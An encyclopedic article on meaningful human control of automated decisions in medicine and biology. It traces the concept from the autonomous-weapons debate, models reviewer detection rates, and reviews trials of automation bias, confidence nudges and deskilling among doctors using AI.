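# Meaningful human control of automated decisions in medicine and biology

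## What meaningful human control means in medicine and biology

An automated system is under meaningful human control when its behavior follows the relevant human reasons and identifiable people are answerable for what it does. Arms control campaigners coined the phrase in discussing weapons that select their own targets. Philosophers and medical ethicists have since applied it to hospitals and laboratories, where software now recommends diagnoses and drug doses, releases test results, renews prescriptions, screens orders for synthetic DNA and sometimes runs experiments. Legislators and professional bodies often require a person to approve what the software proposes. That approval may change a great deal or nothing, depending on what the person knows, how much time they have, and what happens when they refuse.

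Doctors in the United States who are considering an opioid painkiller may see a score from NarxCare, a program that estimates each patient's risk of addiction or drug misuse. The score is advisory, so a doctor who sees a high number and withholds the drug has, on paper, made a clinical judgement. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) describes a woman with endometriosis, a painful disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Her hospital discharged her after she received a high score, without giving her a chance to explain why she might need the drug. It later turned out that her record included her pet's medication, which had contributed to the score.

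Clinicians were in the loop here, and asking the patient one question might have exposed the mistake, but they in effect accepted the software's output. What would have had to be different for that acceptance to count as control?

Meaningful control depends partly on how free clinicians are to depart from a system's advice. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* distinguishes decision support from "effective decision influence". Advice becomes more like a decision when clinicians routinely defer to it, when it determines who gets treatment, or when the institution makes it hard to deviate. NarxCare seems to fit the last description. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, who pointed out in 2022 that doctors who prescribe opioids despite a high NarxCare score risk legal liability and may even lose their authorisation to practise.

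### Where the phrase comes from

In April 2013, Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns against harm from weapons, was addressing an ambiguity in what the British government meant by "human control". A defence minister had just assured Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. Yet under the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine note, an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its sensors alone, as long as the controlling system weighed the legal principles properly. If both statements were official policy, the term could mean almost anything.

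In *Killer Robots* (2013), the organisation Article 36 called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". The operator would need adequate information about the target area, why the system had proposed the target, and the likely effects of an attack. A person would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who weighed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome. The organisation acknowledged that somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, but considered this plainly insufficient by itself.

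*Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a memorandum Article 36 wrote for diplomats in November 2013, gives an example that later writers repeated, in which a person presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop but controls nothing. A doctor who declines to prescribe whenever a risk score is high, without looking further, is in nearly the same position.

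Critics complained that "meaningful" was vague. Article 36 (2016) replied that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until someone spelled out the elements of control, and that the word was meant to mark a threshold that still needed defining. Its own list of elements, which had grown by then, included predictable and reliable technology, and timely human judgement with the potential for timely intervention.

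As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which made it unclear what anyone was supposed to control. The problem carried over to medicine, where different people control an individual prescription, the scoring software, and the hospital's policy of using that software. A hospital can easily have one of these kinds of control without the others.

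### Tracking and tracing

Most later work builds on a philosophical definition from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An action driven by a phobia fails the first condition because the phobia overrides reasons the person recognises, and an action caused by brainwashing fails the second because the reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process by which people decide, and apply the same two conditions to the people and machines together.

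The demand for responsiveness becomes the tracking condition: the system's behaviour has to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. To make this precise they borrow a test that Robert Nozick devised for knowledge, which asks what would happen if the world were different. For an opioid score it would go roughly like this:

- if the patient were misusing opioids, the system would flag her;
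- if she were not, it would not.

Both statements have to hold across a reasonable range of circumstances, and a good record on the cases that happened to come up isn't enough to show that they do. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly but relied on the snow behind the wolves, so it would label a husky in snow as a wolf.

The pet's medication is an irrelevant input, like the snow. If the woman had owned no pet, her score would presumably have been lower, even though her own drug use would have been the same. Other inputs look doubtful for the same reason. Oliva found that the score uses the distance a patient has travelled to a doctor or pharmacy. A long distance may suggest that the patient is collecting prescriptions, or it may only mean that they live in the countryside. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio also cite a study in which 20% of the patients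 whom such measures flagged for apparent "doctor shopping" had a cancer diagnosis and so needed the extra care.

Tracking requires a system to follow the right reasons as well as the facts. A doctor's reasons in pain management include both relieving pain and preventing addiction. Oliva complains that administrators judge the software a success whenever prescriptions fall, regardless of what happens to the patients. If so, even a perfectly accurate score could serve only one of those reasons. The reasons that count may be those of the operator, designers, legislators or policy-makers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition doesn't settle which, and choosing among them is a moral question. A system that meets the tracking condition isn't necessarily good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control over it, and is culpable because of that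 control.

The condition applies to the software and the people using it together. If the software produces a poor score, the combination can still track the facts when the doctor questions the score, but not when the doctor simply obeys it.

Tracing requires that an outcome can be traced to at least one person who understood both the system and their own responsibility for it. Drunk driving is a familiar example. The driver may have been incapable at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. With an automated system, the responsible person may be a designer or a manager. That same person must be in a position to know what the system can and cannot do, and that others may fairly hold them to account for it.

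Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how tracing can fail when nobody has done anything obviously wrong. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume the commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders know they are responsible but overestimate the machine. In a hospital, the developers might know that records can contain stray prescriptions and believe that doctors check, while the doctor knows the decision carries her name but has no idea that a pet's pills could be counted. Together they have all the understanding that tracing requires, but no one person has enough of it. Her signature identifies someone to blame, but that achieves much less than tracing is meant to. Its purpose, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present it, is to ensure that someone along the chain is able and motivated to prevent the bad outcome.

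### Adapting the idea to health

Medicine differs from war in ways that matter for human control. Withholding action is often harmful, as it was for the woman in pain, so a reviewer can't assume that refusing is safe. Patients have preferences about their own treatment that are supposed to count. Hospitals already have rules on liability and consent, and any new form of control has to fit them.

Braun, Hummel and colleagues made an early adaptation of the concept to medicine in *Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making*. They distinguish software that works as a conventional tool, like a stethoscope, from systems that operate almost on their own and from full automation. In their view, control in this setting should mean that patients co-manage their data and that clinicians can decline to use a system or decide against its output. Even when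 there is strong evidence for the software, they think clinicians and patients should still deliberate over the remaining risk and uncertainty.

Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, searched the literature on the subject up to September 2021 and found 42 relevant documents. They concluded that health has no robust concept of meaningful human control. Of the 42 documents, 28 gave the idea one or two paragraphs, and 124 of the 168 passages that mentioned it named no purpose for it. When authors identified who exercises control, they usually named clinicians (25 mentions, against five for patients), and they wrote almost nothing about who should check whether control exists. Authors who discussed the conditions for control agreed on tracking and tracing, but only eight documents mentioned these. The review doesn't cover work published after September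 2021, though the search date is unlikely to explain why so few passages named a purpose.

Hille and colleagues propose dividing human control into three tasks: enabling it, exercising it and evaluating it. Designers and legislators might enable control, clinicians and patients exercise it, and someone else evaluate whether it was real. The division is quite loose, but it is a reason to ask any hospital that claims to have a human in charge who has checked. Hille and colleagues also worry that the label "meaningful human control" (MHC) can make a system look justified without anyone examining how it is used. *Outgrowing the infancy?*, a summary for general readers by Hille, Hummel and Braun, calls this "MHC-washing", after greenwashing.

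Pozzi and Santoni de Sio find both proposals too general. They object that Braun and colleagues give no concrete way to assess whether the clinicians using a particular system actually control it, and that Hille and colleagues never specify the conditions under which control would be secure. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio return to tracking and add a requirement, because a system can respond only to reasons that reach it, and some reach it only if the patient speaks and is believed. When staff give her account less credit than it deserves because a score contradicts it, they commit what philosophers call epistemic injustice, a wrong done to a person as someone who knows things, and the system loses information it needed. Better data would not fully fix this, because some of what the patient knows about her own life and illness was never in the data.

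They make clear that their argument rests on one carefully chosen case, and they allow that a patient's testimony may matter much less in radiology. The argument seems right for the case they chose.

The accounts also differ, most sharply over whether a person must act on each case. Article 36 required a positive human action for every attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that control can survive without a last-moment decision, provided that people have confined the system to circumstances in which it behaves as they intend and that someone still meets the tracing condition. A less sharp difference concerns who that person may be. Their 2018 account accepts any suitable person in the chain of design and use. By 2026 Pozzi and Santoni de Sio hold that in clinical care the chain must include physicians, because a lawmaker or developer cannot account for responsibilities that arise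 between a doctor and a patient. Most writers treat control as a precondition of responsibility, but Hille and colleagues point out that responsibility can also come first, since clinicians may have a duty to make sure that control exists before anything goes wrong.

The 2018 position on acting case by case looks stronger. The person at the fire button acts on every case without controlling any, so individual approval can't be what makes control meaningful. It may still be the best available way to achieve meaningful control if the person approving is properly equipped.

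### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask when a person can do that. They argue that the person needs causal power over the system or its effects, knowledge of the situation (which they call epistemic access), self-control, and fitting intentions. They consider the first three together enough for moral responsibility, but add intentions because someone can be fully responsible and still not care.

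In front of an actual screen, these conditions and the tracking condition come down to five practical requirements.

The reviewer needs information that is independent of the system's output. This requirement follows more from tracking than from Sterz and colleagues. If a doctor knows only the score, her decision can vary only with the score, so she will repeat its errors. An explanation generated from the same record doesn't help much, because it would also include the pet's prescriptions. She could learn something new by talking to the patient or calling the pharmacy.

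She needs the competence to judge what she finds, including knowledge of how this particular system tends to fail. She also needs time and attention. Sterz and colleagues put attention under self-control and give the example of a job overseeing driverless vehicles that is so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it. Time and attention matter more because of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output with too little checking, either by acting on wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag. Throughput pressure, meaning staffing, quotas or incentives that leave less time per case than proper review needs, can prevent effective review even when the reviewer has everything else she needs. It can also affect her intentions, since a person whose pay depends on the number of cases closed has a reason to agree with the system.

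She also needs the authority to refuse. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to influence the system, for example because a stop button doesn't work or a workplace disregards the person's actions by default. Refusal is still a real option when it might lose a doctor her licence, but few doctors will take it often. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* says the institution should specify in advance who reviews a decision, when, with what information and with what power to reverse it. The doctor also needs an alternative, because rejecting the software's plan achieves little if she has no other treatment to offer.

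Finally, the refusal has to take effect before the harm occurs. A doctor who overrules a dosing error after the nurse has given the drug may be able to treat the consequences, but she did not control the dose.

### Before, within limits, or afterwards

People can apply their judgement at different points. Under prior approval, a person must accept each proposed action before it takes effect. Most people picture this arrangement when they hear of a human in the loop, and only under this arrangement could a reviewer have noticed the pet's medication before the hospital sent the patient home. Prior approval works only if the reviewer has what the previous paragraphs describe for every case, throughout the day.

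With preset limits, people decide in advance the bounds inside which the system acts alone and outside which it stops or asks. Automated approval happens inside the bounds, when software accepts an action and lets it take effect without a person reviewing that case. Escalation is handing a case from the software to a person. For example, in one method that Sterz and colleagues describe, the software produces a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the correct one with at least a probability people fix beforehand. The decision goes through automatically if the set has a single member, and a person chooses if it has more than one.

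Participants in the weapons debate had already examined preset limits in the case of sensor-fused shells. A commander chooses an area and a moment, and the shell searches that area for a signature, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strikes the first match. The commander exercises control by choosing a small area and a short time, so that she can know what else is there. Article 36 noted in a memorandum that a tractor or a school bus might give off matching heat. In a later paper, it added that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer run means less control, partly because people and objects move and the commander's intentions may have changed.

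In a clinic, too, limits that cover a narrow group of patients whose condition someone checked this week give more control than limits that cover everyone indefinitely. Escalation works only when the problem shows up in the data that trigger the escalation. A patient's record that includes a pet's pills looks like the record of any patient with many prescriptions, so any boundary on "unusual" cases might have missed it.

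In retrospective review, a person checks all decisions or a sample of them after the event. This can't protect the patients whose cases are reviewed, except where the harm is slow or reversible. It can protect later patients by showing that a system has begun to fail, if the reviewer has the power to stop the system or narrow its limits. Many arrangements combine these forms, and tracing then has to identify more than one person: whoever signed off on the decision, whoever set the system's limits, and whoever was supposed to review the sample.

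### The arithmetic of review

How much protection does a reviewer add? Suppose that the system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong, and that the reviewer's detection rate, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer catches, is *d*. The residual error is the share of all decisions that are wrong and still take effect after review:

residual error = *e*(1 − *d*)

If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day with an error rate of *e* = 1%, ten are wrong. A reviewer who catches a share *d* = 0.9 of the errors leaves one uncorrected, while a reviewer with *d* = 0.3 leaves seven. Both count as "the human in the loop", and their approval rates are similar, at 99.1% for the first and 99.7% for the second. Approval rates alone therefore give very little information about *d*. Estimating it requires knowing which decisions were wrong, and the errors must be the system's own, because a reviewer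 who is excellent at spotting impossible doses may still miss a plausible patient record that contains some of a dog's data.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer never overturns a correct decision. If she wrongly overturns 1% of the 990 correct ones, she adds about ten errors a day, as many as the software made before review. In medicine, these errors can't be dismissed as caution, because a wrongful refusal can leave someone untreated.

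Reviewing 1,000 cases at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, more than four people can work in eight-hour shifts without a break. If the hospital assigns one person for one shift, that person has 28.8 seconds per case. A human still approves every decision, but *d* will very probably have changed, because half a minute is not enough to read a history or ring a pharmacy. Even at two minutes per case, it is hard to stay suspicious, because only one case in a hundred is wrong. A reviewer would meet an error about once every three hours and twenty minutes and spend the rest of the time confirming that the software was right.

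By the same formula, review and better software are partly interchangeable. A system with *e* = 0.1% and no reviewer leaves one error a day, the same as the worse system with the good reviewer, and frees 33 hours of skilled work. This is the basic case for automated approval. It holds only if *e* is known with some confidence and the errors are no worse in kind than those a person would have let through. The second condition is needed because the formula counts a delayed refill and a fatal dose as one error each.

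A natural response to a low detection rate is to add a second checker. If each of two reviewers catches 90% of errors, it seems that they should leave 10% of 10%, which is one error every ten days in place of one a day. The multiplication is correct only if their misses are independent, meaning that the second reviewer is just as good on the errors that the first one missed as on errors in general. The formula that always holds is

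residual error = *e*(1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂*)

where *d*₁ is the first reviewer's detection rate and *d*₂* is the second reviewer's detection rate on the errors that got past the first. Errors that get past a good reviewer are mostly the hard ones, so *d*₂* will usually be lower than the second reviewer's overall rate. If it is 0.2, the pair leaves 0.8 errors a day, hardly better than one person alone, for another 33 hours of work. If the second reviewer misses everything that the first missed, the extra check adds nothing.

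Two doctors who read the same score from the same faulty record will tend to miss the same thing. So will two who trained together, face the same quota, or each assume the other is checking properly. Their independence has to be arranged. For example, the second reviewer might form a judgement before seeing the software's output or the colleague's verdict, and might work from a different source, such as the patient.

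## Doctors given wrong advice: trials of automation bias

A hospital cannot easily measure what share of wrong recommendations its reviewers catch, because nobody knows for certain which recommendations were wrong. Researchers therefore plant the errors themselves, attaching bad advice to cases with a settled diagnosis and counting how many doctors follow it. The results are fairly discouraging, though how much of the problem comes from automation itself is less clear than it first appears.

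### How the bias works

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* gives the usual names for the two forms of this bias, commission errors (acting on wrong advice) and omission errors (missing what the software did not flag). A doctor who withholds a painkiller because of a mistaken risk score has made a commission error. Some programs mark suspicious tissue on colonoscopy video, and a doctor who has got used to waiting for these marks may make an omission error by moving the camera past a growth the program missed. Omission errors are probably harder to guard against, because the screen shows no advice for the doctor to question.

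The simplest proposed cause of automation bias is that deferring saves effort. Checking a recommendation properly can take as long as making the diagnosis from scratch, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Another possible cause is anchoring, in which a doctor who has seen a suggested diagnosis tends to look for findings that fit it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do as AI say* that doctors typically ask a colleague for advice after an initial look at the case, whereas software may answer before they have looked.

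Reviewers also learn to trust a tool that is usually right, and they check it less closely as its record grows. Experimenters can produce this effect deliberately, as Dratsch and colleagues did with radiologists by making the tool's first ten suggestions all correct. Trusting a tool with a good record is reasonable, and the habit fails only in the rare cases where the tool is wrong, but those are the cases the reviewer is there to catch.

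Finally, nobody may feel responsible, for example when doctors and developers each rely on the other to check. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of a trial's registry entry, lists this diffusion of responsibility alongside overconfidence in technology and "cognitive offloading" (relying on the machine instead of one's own reasoning).

Experiments are better at measuring how far doctors go wrong than at showing which of these causes was responsible. The causes still matter because they call for different remedies. For example, asking doctors to decide before seeing the advice might help with anchoring, but it doesn't reduce the effort of checking that advice.

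### Forty-four trained doctors

The registry entry is for a trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences. The 44 doctors they chose should have been hard to mislead, because all had completed 20 hours of training on large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, including how to evaluate the output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

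Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional diagnostic resources and, if they wished, open a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each case. The recommendations were unaltered for 22 of the doctors. For the other 22, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. The registry entry describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones a trained doctor should be able to identify.

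The doctors listed their three leading diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians who didn't know which group each doctor was in graded the answers.

Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors given unaltered advice got the most likely diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

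These averages understate the effect of the planted errors, because half of the cases in the group with flawed advice came with sound advice. If doctors in that group did as well on their three sound cases as the other group did, they got the most likely diagnosis right in only about 62% of the three flawed ones, which would put the detection rate at very roughly 0.6. This estimate uses the unadjusted averages, and a few of the wrong answers would have been wrong even without the bad advice. But it includes doctors who never looked at the advice. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the doctors who read the bad recommendations presumably did worse than 62%.

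The trial was small, took place in one country and used cases on paper. The doctors couldn't question a patient, so they had less to check the advice against than they would have in a clinic. But they had twelve and a half minutes a case, which is generous for a busy clinic. The advice was also wrong far more often than a hospital would knowingly accept in a tool it bought. A doctor who notices one bad recommendation early has good reason to distrust the rest, so the same doctors might well catch a smaller share of the errors if only one recommendation in a hundred were wrong.

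### Would any wrong advice have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source. A misleading referral letter or a confident but mistaken colleague might have lowered the scores just as much. The trial compared wrong and correct advice, both from ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether wrong advice lowers scores more when it comes from a machine.

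Giving a third group of doctors the same flawed text under a senior consultant's name would largely settle this. If they also scored around 73%, the objection would be right, and "automation" would be the wrong word for the effect. If they scored 80%, more than half of the gap between the original groups would be due to the source being a machine. A stricter design would also give a fourth group sound advice under the consultant's name, in case doctors follow good advice less readily when it comes from software.

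Gaube and colleagues had already run a similar study with chest X-rays. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine in the United States and Canada, and gave each of them eight cases with a written diagnosis attached. Two of the eight diagnoses were wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled it as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist.

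Wrong advice made both groups of doctors much less accurate, and the label made no significant difference. Each doctor received wrong advice on two cases, and 42% of the internal and emergency physicians and 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both. With so few such cases per doctor, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the label, but its results still favour the view of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

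It may not carry over completely to chatbots. The 2021 advice was a short note in a radiologist's style, whereas ChatGPT writes fluent paragraphs with reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions the worry that fluent, assured language makes the bias more likely, but says that none of the studies it found had tested this directly. The extra group in Lahore would not quite test this either, since both versions would be equally fluent.

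The objection matters very little for the patient, because a reviewer who misses four errors in ten leaves the same errors uncorrected whether she was deferring to a machine or would have deferred to anyone. It matters more for choosing a remedy. If doctors tend to follow whatever diagnosis they see first, teaching them about the weaknesses of AI will not help much, and 20 hours of such teaching evidently didn't make the Lahore doctors safe.

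The trial also had no group that worked without advice. The score of 73% could therefore mean that wrong advice made doctors perform worse than they would have alone, or only that they lacked the help the other group received. Other experiments suggest that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study in which incorrect recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline, while correct ones improved it a great deal.

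### When the outcomes contradict the software

A doctor who follows a bad tool might eventually learn to distrust it by seeing how her patients do. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this possibility in two online experiments with 223 physicians.

In the first, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, chose whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels did not predict who would benefit from the drug, since in both categories 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it.

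The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards they rated how well it worked on a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50 for everyone (70% minus 20%). They rated it 69.5 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" ones. So many patients missed out on a useful drug because of the false label, and the physicians ended up believing that the label had been about right.

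Part of the reason is that the physicians' own choices shaped the evidence. An average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high" patients and 17 of the 30 "low" ones. At the experiment's recovery rates, she would see about 19 recoveries in the "high" category and 14 in the "low" one, although the patients in the two categories didn't differ. Someone who glanced at the totals would conclude that the software was right. To find the mistake, she had to compare the two categories separately among treated and untreated patients, but she had left only about three "high" patients untreated.

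This can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians treated 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones. On average, they left about 19 "low" patients untreated, some 13 of whom would have recovered anyway. Despite plenty of evidence that the drug was useless, they rated its effectiveness at 47 for the "low" patients and 68 for the "high" ones, when the correct answer was zero for both. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality, which arises easily when people take a treatment often and recover often.

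In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI did not predict how they handed out the drug, and neither did how reliable they thought the system was. Similarly, Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists rated advice labelled as coming from AI as poorer in quality but followed it as much as other advice. A hospital that surveys its staff and finds them sceptical of the software therefore learns very little about how often they detect wrong advice.

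These results support only limited conclusions. The physicians knew nothing about a patient except the label. They weren't told whether the system had been validated, and Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that relying on it could have been sensible given that uncertainty. Participants also reported their own profession on a survey platform. The same team had found the same pattern in 2025 among ordinary internet users, in a version of the task that didn't attribute the labels to an AI. As with the Lahore trial, the problem may be how people treat any official-looking classification.

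Evidence from real consultations is somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's assessment. A classification program could hardly tell the two sets apart, and there were no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is decent evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's text. But the trial doesn't show how often doctors catch wrong advice, because nobody planted errors, and where the chatbot and the doctor agree, the notes will look alike however carefully the doctor thought.

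### A traffic light for advice

Perhaps software can warn doctors about bad advice if they can't spot it themselves. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this on 72 physicians with AI training in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Much as before, the physicians were given six vignettes and optional recommendations, now from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups received three recommendations with planted errors, but only one group received a nudge with them.

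The nudge had two parts, and both appeared when the doctor opened the recommendation. At the top was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was there to stop the doctor expecting perfection. Below it came a rating of this particular recommendation, as a number and a coloured light. Three LLMs from different families supplied the rating, and the software took their mean. The registry entry, as Syfrah (2026) reproduces it, gives the rule for the colours:

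- red if the mean confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy;
- orange if it was at or above that level but short of 100%;
- green only if all three models were in complete agreement, and even then with the standard warnings.

Orange is the cleverest part of the design, since it asks for some scrutiny even when the advice is probably right.

Doctors nudged by a coloured light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain, but the interval also includes trivial ones.

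The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, but judging control requires separate results for the three cases with wrong advice and the three with correct advice. If the whole gain came from the cases with wrong advice, it was about 15 points on those. It could also have been 20 points on those and a loss of 5 on the cases with correct advice, because an orange or red light can lead a doctor to reject a sound recommendation. The average is the same in both scenarios, but in the second the nudge harms some patients while helping others. The registered outcomes were diagnostic reasoning and the most likely diagnosis, with no measure of minutes per case, so a hospital can't tell from the score how much time the nudge takes. Reading a colour takes a moment, but a red light helps only if the doctor then checks the advice, which takes longer.

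A more basic worry is that the researchers planted the mistakes in ChatGPT's advice, so the other three models had no particular reason to share them. Models that learned from much the same medical text may make the same real mistake about an unusual patient, and the light would then turn green for a wrong diagnosis. The same problem arises with two human checkers whose misses aren't independent. Doctors who have learned to look hard at red cases may also look less hard at green ones, so a nudge against commission errors could cause omission errors. A trial could check this fairly easily by using mistakes ChatGPT made on its own.

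### Deciding first, reflecting and explaining

The obvious remedy for anchoring is to make doctors commit to an answer before seeing the software's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a study in which clinicians were noticeably more likely to defer to the AI when its suggestion came before their own judgement. The effect was particularly strong when they saw the model's explanation first.

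*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage for deciding first. Seventy American clinicians used a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. Some saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and others gave theirs first. Clinicians scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but clinicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

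These results are easier to reconcile than they seem. Nobody had tampered with the model in Everett and colleagues' trial, and it averaged 87% on its own. Deferring to an adviser that good raises the score, so an arrangement that encourages deference will look like a success. The order that gives the best average on ordinary cases may therefore be the wrong one for catching errors. A hospital that keeps the doctor in place specifically to catch errors should choose the order using evidence from cases where the software is wrong, which Everett and colleagues' trial wasn't designed to provide.

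When clinicians answered first, the model could read their answers, and Everett and colleagues found that it tended to repeat them. In a sample of cases, the model's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. This overlap may reassure clinicians without giving them any new evidence. The fix is presumably to withhold the clinician's answer until the model has produced its own. Cases also took about a minute longer when clinicians answered first (688 seconds on average, compared with 631), although the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions.

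A milder version is to show advice only on request, which Gaube and colleagues suggested might reduce over-reliance. In the first Lahore trial, consulting ChatGPT was voluntary, but most doctors consulted it and its errors still affected their decisions.

Prompts that force reflection make the doctor do some explicit reasoning before she can finish. Everett and colleagues built one into their system, which set the clinician's and the model's diagnoses side by side, marked where they disagreed and criticised each. An earlier trial with the same vignettes and an unmodified model had found no significant benefit from AI, so the structure may have helped, though comparisons across separate trials are weak evidence. Even so, when clinicians answered first and then consulted the model, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases.

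The Lahore trials suggest that prompting doctors to reflect does not always protect them from wrong advice. The answer sheet required every doctor to list the findings against each diagnosis, much as a reflective prompt would. The doctors given flawed advice filled in the same sheet and were still misled, though they might have done even worse without it. A doctor who has accepted a wrong diagnosis can list a minor finding against it and carry on.

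Explanations have a mixed record of helping doctors catch a model's errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports on a study by Jabbour and colleagues, who showed clinicians predictions from a systematically biased model. Accuracy dropped to 61.7%, and adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations can occasionally increase trust in a wrong recommendation. By contrast, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats of explanation in radiology vignettes and found that setting out the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The format probably matters a good deal, because a chain of reasoning gives a doctor individual steps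 to test against the image.

One finding from before the traffic-light display supports displays of confidence. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, doctors who relied on wrong advice felt less sure of their diagnosis than those who got it right. They already had some doubt that a display could build on, though evidently not enough to change their answer.

### Whether reviewers keep the skill

All of these remedies depend on the doctor being able to find the right answer without the software. If years of working with it weaken that ability, better prompts will not restore it.

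The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, an observational study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. Ynet's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that four centres in Poland began using detection software routinely in late 2021. It says the study counted only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 before the change and 648 after, by 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000.

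The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before the change and in 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If the fall reflects a real change in the doctors, they missed adenomas they would previously have found in about 39 of the 648 later patients.

The main objection is that nobody could randomise the comparison between procedures done before and after the software arrived, although the centres randomly assigned later procedures to go ahead with or without it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the centres may have been busier. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody had recorded.

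The result is harder to interpret because the detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3% in the later period, according to eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers*. So doctors with the software found fewer adenomas than the same group had found without it a few months earlier. The doctors' own performance may have slipped so far that the software couldn't make up for it, or detection may have fallen for some unrelated reason, whether the AI was on or off. The introduction to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that recent real-world studies have questioned how much such software helps, which would be compatible with either explanation.

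In an interview with GI & Hepatology News, republished by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, and that they interpreted it as "a genuine change in behavior". A problem at one hospital is therefore a less likely explanation, though a change in patients across all four centres would produce the same pattern. All the doctors were very experienced, and the results may not apply to others, according to a Scimex press release. Beginners might lose less because they have less skill to lose, or they might never acquire the skill.

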